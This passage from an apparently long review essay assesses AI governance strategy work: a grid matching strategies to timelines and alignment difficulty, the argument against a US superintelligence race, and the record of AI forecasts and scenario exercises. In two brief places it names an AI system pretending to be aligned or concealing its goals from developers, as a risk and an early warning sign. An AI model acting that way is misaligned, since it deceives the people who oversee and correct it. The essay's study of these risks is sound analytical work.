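The other axis is alignment difficulty, from 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current methods such as training AI on human feedback are enough. Levels 4 to 7 require methods that are still experimental, such as probes that read a model's internal workings. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The paper shows its preferences as a heat map, and its text gives roughly this grid:

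| Time until TAI | Easy alignment | Moderate alignment | Very hard alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development with closer oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Global Moratorium |
| Under 5 years | Strategic Advantage | Strategic Advantage or Global Moratorium | Global Moratorium |

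Under Cooperative Development, regulators have time to learn and defensive technology has time to spread if timelines are long and alignment is easy. Cooperative Development also concentrates power the least of the three strategies. It is the easiest to abandon because governments can tighten its rules until they amount to a moratorium, whereas an arms race is hard to stop.

If timelines are short and alignment is easy, the main danger is that people will misuse AI that obeys them. Defense takes longer than attack because an attacker needs only a working tool, while defenders have to persuade a whole society to adopt theirs. A central project could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading in the meantime, but it would lead to an arms race and be a single point of failure if someone corrupted it.

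If timelines are short and alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the AI race, because nobody can control the resulting AI. The paper calls this a "suicide race". The task is then to prove the danger and stop all developers, but a partial moratorium could be worse than none, because it might slow the most careful developers and let reckless ones catch up.

Short timelines with moderate alignment difficulty are the hardest case to judge. In this scenario, alignment is possible if developers work rigorously, but an AI system may pretend to be aligned, and regulators might not notice. A government project could spend as much as it liked on alignment research, though a race would pressure it to spend less. According to the paper, the choice between Strategic Advantage and Global Moratorium depends on the exact level of difficulty and on other assumptions.

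### How reliable the grid is

These preferences are the judgement of three people, Martin and two colleagues, who explain their reasoning at length but don't use a model or a survey, and don't score the strategies. They also ask the reader to start with no preference among the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic, and to assume that all three are feasible. That includes assuming that China might negotiate in good faith and that regulators could write safety tests that work.

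The paper is inconsistent about which strategy is best if timelines are short and alignment is easy. Its summary favors Strategic Advantage, but its discussion of Global Moratorium calls a moratorium optimal under short timelines even if alignment is straightforward, because of misuse and war. The grid assumes that each strategy is feasible, and on that assumption the second view seems right, since a working moratorium would prevent the misuse without an arms race. The case for Strategic Advantage mostly depends on cooperation failing, which the grid was supposed to set aside.

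The paper is also inconsistent about Strategic Advantage. In one place it says the strategy benefits from *easier* alignment, and in another that it wins "as alignment gets harder". At difficulty levels 5 and 6, the range where the strategy is favoured also extends to longer timelines. These statements could be reconciled if that range were a band that starts at short timelines and easy alignment and widens towards moderate difficulty. But the paper also says that extremely short timelines, with TAI in about 2027, favour a moratorium even if alignment is fairly easy. A policymaker couldn't safely use these boundaries to choose a strategy.

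The paper also links other parameters to the two axes. According to the paper, shorter timelines would probably bring a faster takeoff (the final advance to very powerful AI), and harder alignment would probably favour attackers over defenders. These links are plausible, but they may not hold in every world. For example, alignment might be very hard while cheap improvements in cybersecurity and biodefence give defenders the upper hand. The grid has the same strategy for that world as for one where attackers dominate.

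The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, carried out a similar exercise with more options. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues rate nine "strategic visions" on feasibility and their effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war, and a small group seizing power. Their ratings are also subjective, but they also consider which policies would help under many visions. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of them, while a larger US lead over China is less valuable in visions that rely on a balance of power. This is closer to the robust strategies that AI Clarity promised in its agenda, because a government can improve cybersecurity without first deciding which vision is right.

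### The case against racing

In the same month as the strategy paper, Katzke co-wrote a much harsher assessment of racing. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a US race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

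The first danger is war. A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include a way to defeat its nuclear deterrent. A rival that understood this would have good reason to attack US data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike. If it could steal the model instead, the US would lose its lead. The second danger is loss of control. Gradual progress would let rivals keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which gives developers the least time to make the system safe. The third danger is that the few people in charge of a system that could overpower foreign armies could also use it to overpower opponents at home, and might end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

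Supporters of racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table prints the last two payoffs in the reverse of the usual order.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so inspections could give enough assurance even if they were far from perfect.

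The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If that value were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 percent confident in its rival's restraint. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that leaders may value victory this highly, especially if they trust their engineers and expect to control the system themselves. A concentration of power that is terrible for citizens might not deter the person who would hold it. One commenter made the related point that mutual restraint could be best for both populations while each state still preferred to win alone.

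Trust is the other weak point. In an example from the paper, the US government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If the US government considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build the superintelligence. To change that decision, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10 percent, or leaders would have to give more weight to the other dangers.

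Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because a superintelligence project would need enormous, visible data centres. Their later AI Frontiers article, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*, compares the $100 billion to $500 billion promised for the Stargate data-centre project with the Manhattan Project's inflation-adjusted cost of about $30 billion. But they concede that verification would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or found much more efficient algorithms. A supporter of racing quoted in the 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers treaty compliance nearly impossible to enforce.

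*The Manhattan Trap* does not refute every version of Strategic Advantage. A government might centralise AI development to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists, without expecting to dominate other states. But a rival might doubt that motive and respond as if the race had begun.

### Feasibility and the events of 2026

Martin and colleagues made a separate ranking of how easily the AI governance community could persuade governments and companies to adopt each strategy. Cooperative Development came first, Strategic Advantage second and Global Moratorium last. Events in 2026 mostly support the first and last places, though the proposals don't fit neatly into the three categories.

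The proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, mostly belong to Cooperative Development. In November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the risks depend on how developers build AI, including which safeguards they use, how they test them, and whether they are willing or required to hold back a model when something looks wrong. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block individual unsafe models, which would be a small, conditional version of a moratorium.

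Neither approach has become federal law. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described US legislation as largely stalled but expected that to change once Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 relies on voluntary commitments.

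Supporters of a moratorium now have a bill in Congress. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban would also cover much of what others call AGI. The ban would apply only in the US, but the bill would commit the government to seek international agreements. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some employees of AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

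The second place is harder to check, because these measures would regulate private companies rather than nationalise them. Cooperative Development comes first as the strategy that governments and companies find easiest to adopt, but the grid rules it out if TAI is only a few years away. Martin and colleagues thought voluntary commitments might be enough if developers were responsible and AI improved slowly, but they expected the incentives to race to be too strong on very short timelines.

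## Does scenario planning guide AI strategy better than forecasting?

Corin Katzke made the program's main argument for scenario planning in a February 2024 post. Katzke argued that AI experts and skilled forecasters both predict AI badly, and that governments can't wait for better predictions before they choose a strategy. Planners could still make progress, in Katzke's view, by comparing strategies across several plausible futures. Most of the argument is about the poor predictions, and Katzke largely assumed that governments can't wait.

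Convergence Analysis presented scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Katzke expected most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others, so someone would still have to judge which scenarios were more likely. Scenario planning would help "identify the right questions to forecast".

The claim of urgency is the easiest to accept, because forecasters might not agree that TAI is close until it is too late to act. The other two claims need more testing.

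### How well people predict AI

Katzke's evidence about experts came from the same large survey of AI researchers that Qureshi reviewed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked a random half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to become 50 percent likely, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within a fixed number of years. The two versions should give similar answers, but the median for machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

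Framing effects show that the answers are unstable, but only real outcomes can show which way they are wrong. In October 2023, the surveyed researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, on 20 November 2026 released a proof made with the company's model Claude. Members of the community around Lean, a proof-checking language, certified it the next day. Alpöge had guided Claude for months, so a strict reading of the survey question might not count this as AI solving the problem alone. Even so, the 27-year forecast looks far too long.

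Forecasting has a different difficulty, because forecasters usually start from how often similar events happened in the past, and there is no record of how often civilisations survive the arrival of TAI. Katzke cited an analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which Metaculus only "narrowly" beat chance. A second analysis, of other AI questions, was more favourable to Metaculus but agreed that AI questions tend to be harder than most. On yes-or-no questions, Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207. This score averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and always answering "50 percent" scores 0.25. Metaculus did about as well as someone who says "71 percent" every time and is right 71 percent of the time, which is accurate enough to be useful but a weak basis for a treaty.

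Katzke's last piece of evidence was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various threats. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and rewarded participants for persuading each other. After months of debate, the experts still gave AI a much higher probability of causing human extinction than the superforecasters did.

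A commenter on LessWrong found this less puzzling than Katzke did, and quoted Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters. McCluskey hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He said many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why that might be wrong. If his account is right, the tournament is weak evidence about what well-informed people could achieve.

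The institute later scored the 38 questions (of 172) whose answers were known. Four concerned AI benchmarks:

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

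Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off, which fits McCluskey's account. The four results aren't independent, since a general speed-up in AI would raise them all. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Individual forecasters also did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen.

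Later forecasts have a mixed record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert on its panel expected AI to score 33 percent on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. People who made predictions for 2025 in a separate survey did much better. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. These forecasts covered about a year and came from people who mostly expected fast progress, so they don't show that anyone can predict when TAI will arrive.

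The more serious problem is that a good short-range record doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust, so a government that hires the most accurate forecasters still won't know which of them is right about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about existential risk. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that people in the 2025 survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. These results support Katzke's pessimism better than the Metaculus score does.

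### Where the comparison needs a forecast

Bad forecasts would matter less if planners could choose a strategy without them. Here is a simple test with two strategies and two scenarios, using invented figures for the chance that each strategy prevents catastrophe.

| Strategy | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperation | 95% | 10% |
| Moratorium | 85% | 50% |

Cooperation is more likely to succeed than a moratorium if alignment is easy, but less likely if alignment is hard. If *p* is the probability that alignment is hard, cooperation succeeds with probability 0.95 − 0.85*p* and a moratorium with probability 0.85 − 0.35*p*. Both probabilities are 78 percent at *p* = 0.2, and the moratorium is more likely to succeed at any higher *p*.

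The scenarios usefully narrow a vague argument about AI risk to the question of whether alignment is more than 20 percent likely to be hard. Two advisers who put the probability at 30 and 90 percent should both choose the moratorium, so they don't need to agree on the number. But if their estimates are 10 and 30 percent, the policy depends on which one is accepted, and more work on the scenarios won't settle that.

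A planner could try to do without a forecast by choosing the strategy with the better worst case, which is close to what AI Clarity meant by a robust strategy. The planner would then always choose the moratorium, even if alignment had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being hard. In that case, the choice would reduce the chance of success by almost ten percentage points to guard against something very unlikely.

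The success rates in the table are themselves forecasts. If a moratorium works only 75 percent of the time when alignment is easy, the break-even point rises from 20 to 33 percent. Scenario planning can work without forecasts only when one option is at least as good as the others in every scenario. Better cybersecurity at AI developers may be such a case, but the choice between cooperation and a moratorium isn't.

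Predicting what would happen *within* a scenario might still be easier than predicting which scenario will occur. Katzke argued that the four futures of Kilian and colleagues could be no more reliable than the expert forecasts behind them. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, saying that experts might argue about when AGI will arrive but still roughly agree on how one development would affect another. Scenarios built on those shared beliefs could be more accurate than the experts' direct predictions, and someone could assign probabilities to the scenarios later.

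Katzke accepted this in principle but doubted that experts agreed on enough of the dynamics. Kilian and colleagues' 14 parameters form 91 pairs (14 × 13 / 2), and experts would have to agree about how each pair interacts. Even if they did, framing effects might distort their answers, though Katzke thought conditional forecasts might be less vulnerable. Working through 91 pairs is daunting for someone trying to map the whole future of AI, but many decisions depend on far fewer relations, and the example above needs only four success rates.

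Katzke wanted data on whether conditional forecasts converge. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot of such forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, using 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. In one question, participants assumed that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, then estimated the chance that progress would more than triple in speed. This is the right kind of question, but 18 people are too few to show whether the wider field agrees.

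### What scenarios do to judgement

Outside AI, there is some evidence that imagining scenarios can make forecasts worse. In experiments that Philip Tetlock, who studies expert prediction, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts imagined in detail how different political futures might come about, then estimated how likely each was. Their probabilities for futures that couldn't occur together added up to more than 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this error. A detailed story makes an outcome easier to picture, and people mistake that for evidence. AI Clarity concentrates on short timelines and catastrophes, and describing those futures in detail could make them seem likelier than they are.

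In a 2013 experiment by Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf, management students who worked through a scenario exercise were less influenced by how a business problem was framed. The same effect would be useful in AI strategy, because framing strongly affects AI forecasts, but a result from a classroom exercise may not hold for a government deciding whether to race China. The two findings are compatible, since a scenario exercise might help people notice options they had missed while making them worse at judging the odds.

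This is a good reason to separate the two tasks, as Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed in *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020). Planners imagine several futures and identify early events that would show which one is approaching. Forecasters then estimate the probabilities of those events. For AI, an early event might be a model that conceals its goals from its developers, which would make hard alignment more likely.

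The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for good questions without starting from scenarios. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked together for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. Scenario planning therefore isn't the only way to find good questions, but it may be the better way when the aim is to choose a strategy, because the answer to a question can greatly change people's beliefs about risk without changing which policy is best.

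Assigning a probability to a whole scenario is harder than forecasting a single event, because no real future matches every detail. The institute's expert panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and the institute first reported a 23 percent chance of the rapid scenario. It corrected this after criticism, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* explains. The average expert had expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. That is different from a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, because the survey would give the same number if every expert were certain that progress would be moderate and that 23 percent of the panel would still call it rapid.

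### AI 2027 and its changing forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combined the two methods in another way. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is one detailed story about AI progress up to the end of 2027, with numerical predictions. In the story, AI systems take over all coding at a leading company and then develop into superintelligence within a year.

The story in AI 2027 could be checked because it contains numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent. The best score on a software-engineering test in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, not the predicted 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Nobody could grade Kilian and colleagues' scenarios "Balancing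 Act" and "Emergence" this way.

The group's forecasts have moved a lot since then. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and felt somewhat more confident in them.

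Less than three months later, they made a much bigger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their most aggressive forecast in August had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. They now think that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

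This episode supports Katzke's first claim, since specialists with a detailed model were badly surprised within three months. METR's estimate is uncertain (METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace), so the specialists may have to change their minds again. But the episode also shows why strategists need forecasts. In February 2026, Lifland's median for full coding automation was the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. That probably put TAI more than five years away, where AI Clarity's strategy grid favours Cooperative Development if alignment is easy. If TAI arrives before 2028, the same grid favours Strategic Advantage. Lifland and colleagues themselves want developers to pause or slow down because they don't think companies are on track to align such a system, so their advice depends as much on a forecast about alignment as on the date.

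### Scenario sets without probabilities

Other organisations have published scenarios without saying how likely they are. The Centre for Future Generations developed its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025, and exchanged criticism with other researchers at regular meetings of Convergence's AI Scenarios Network. The Centre's 20 outside experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, as well as Bullock and Qureshi from AI Clarity. Its five scenarios range from a plateau in AI progress to a rapid takeoff, and each has two endings. The Centre considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than ask which was most probable.

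The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, but it also makes some forecasts. Its opening summary calls non-disruptive scenarios "unlikely". The think tank also estimated how AI would score in each scenario on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. For the end of 2025, it gave a score of 1.21 in takeoff, the fastest scenario, which matched Metaculus's median prediction. A policymaker who treated takeoff as an extreme case would have been surprised that forecasters expected this score. In the plateau scenario, progress stalls by late 2026, which now looks wrong.

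In June 2026, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, replacing a set from 2023 because AI had advanced so much. It also left out likelihoods, arguing that more data and probability calculations can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too strong, since AI's advances were new data that changed which futures were worth planning for.

The UK government wants officials to test each policy against all five of its scenarios, asking what would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what they should change now. The scenarios assume no new UK policy so that officials can add their own. The report describes how the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the method. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable and kept only the three scenarios in which it is. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check and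 refine them. Dropping the two slow scenarios was a forecast. It may well have been sensible, but the department didn't state a probability, so no one can score the forecast later.

No government is known to have changed a specific decision because of AI Clarity's scenarios or the Centre for Future Generations'. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but the health department's case study ends with improved scenarios and doesn't mention a policy change. A department could test the effect with little effort by writing down its preferred policy and how likely it thinks each scenario is before the exercise, then comparing both with its views afterwards.
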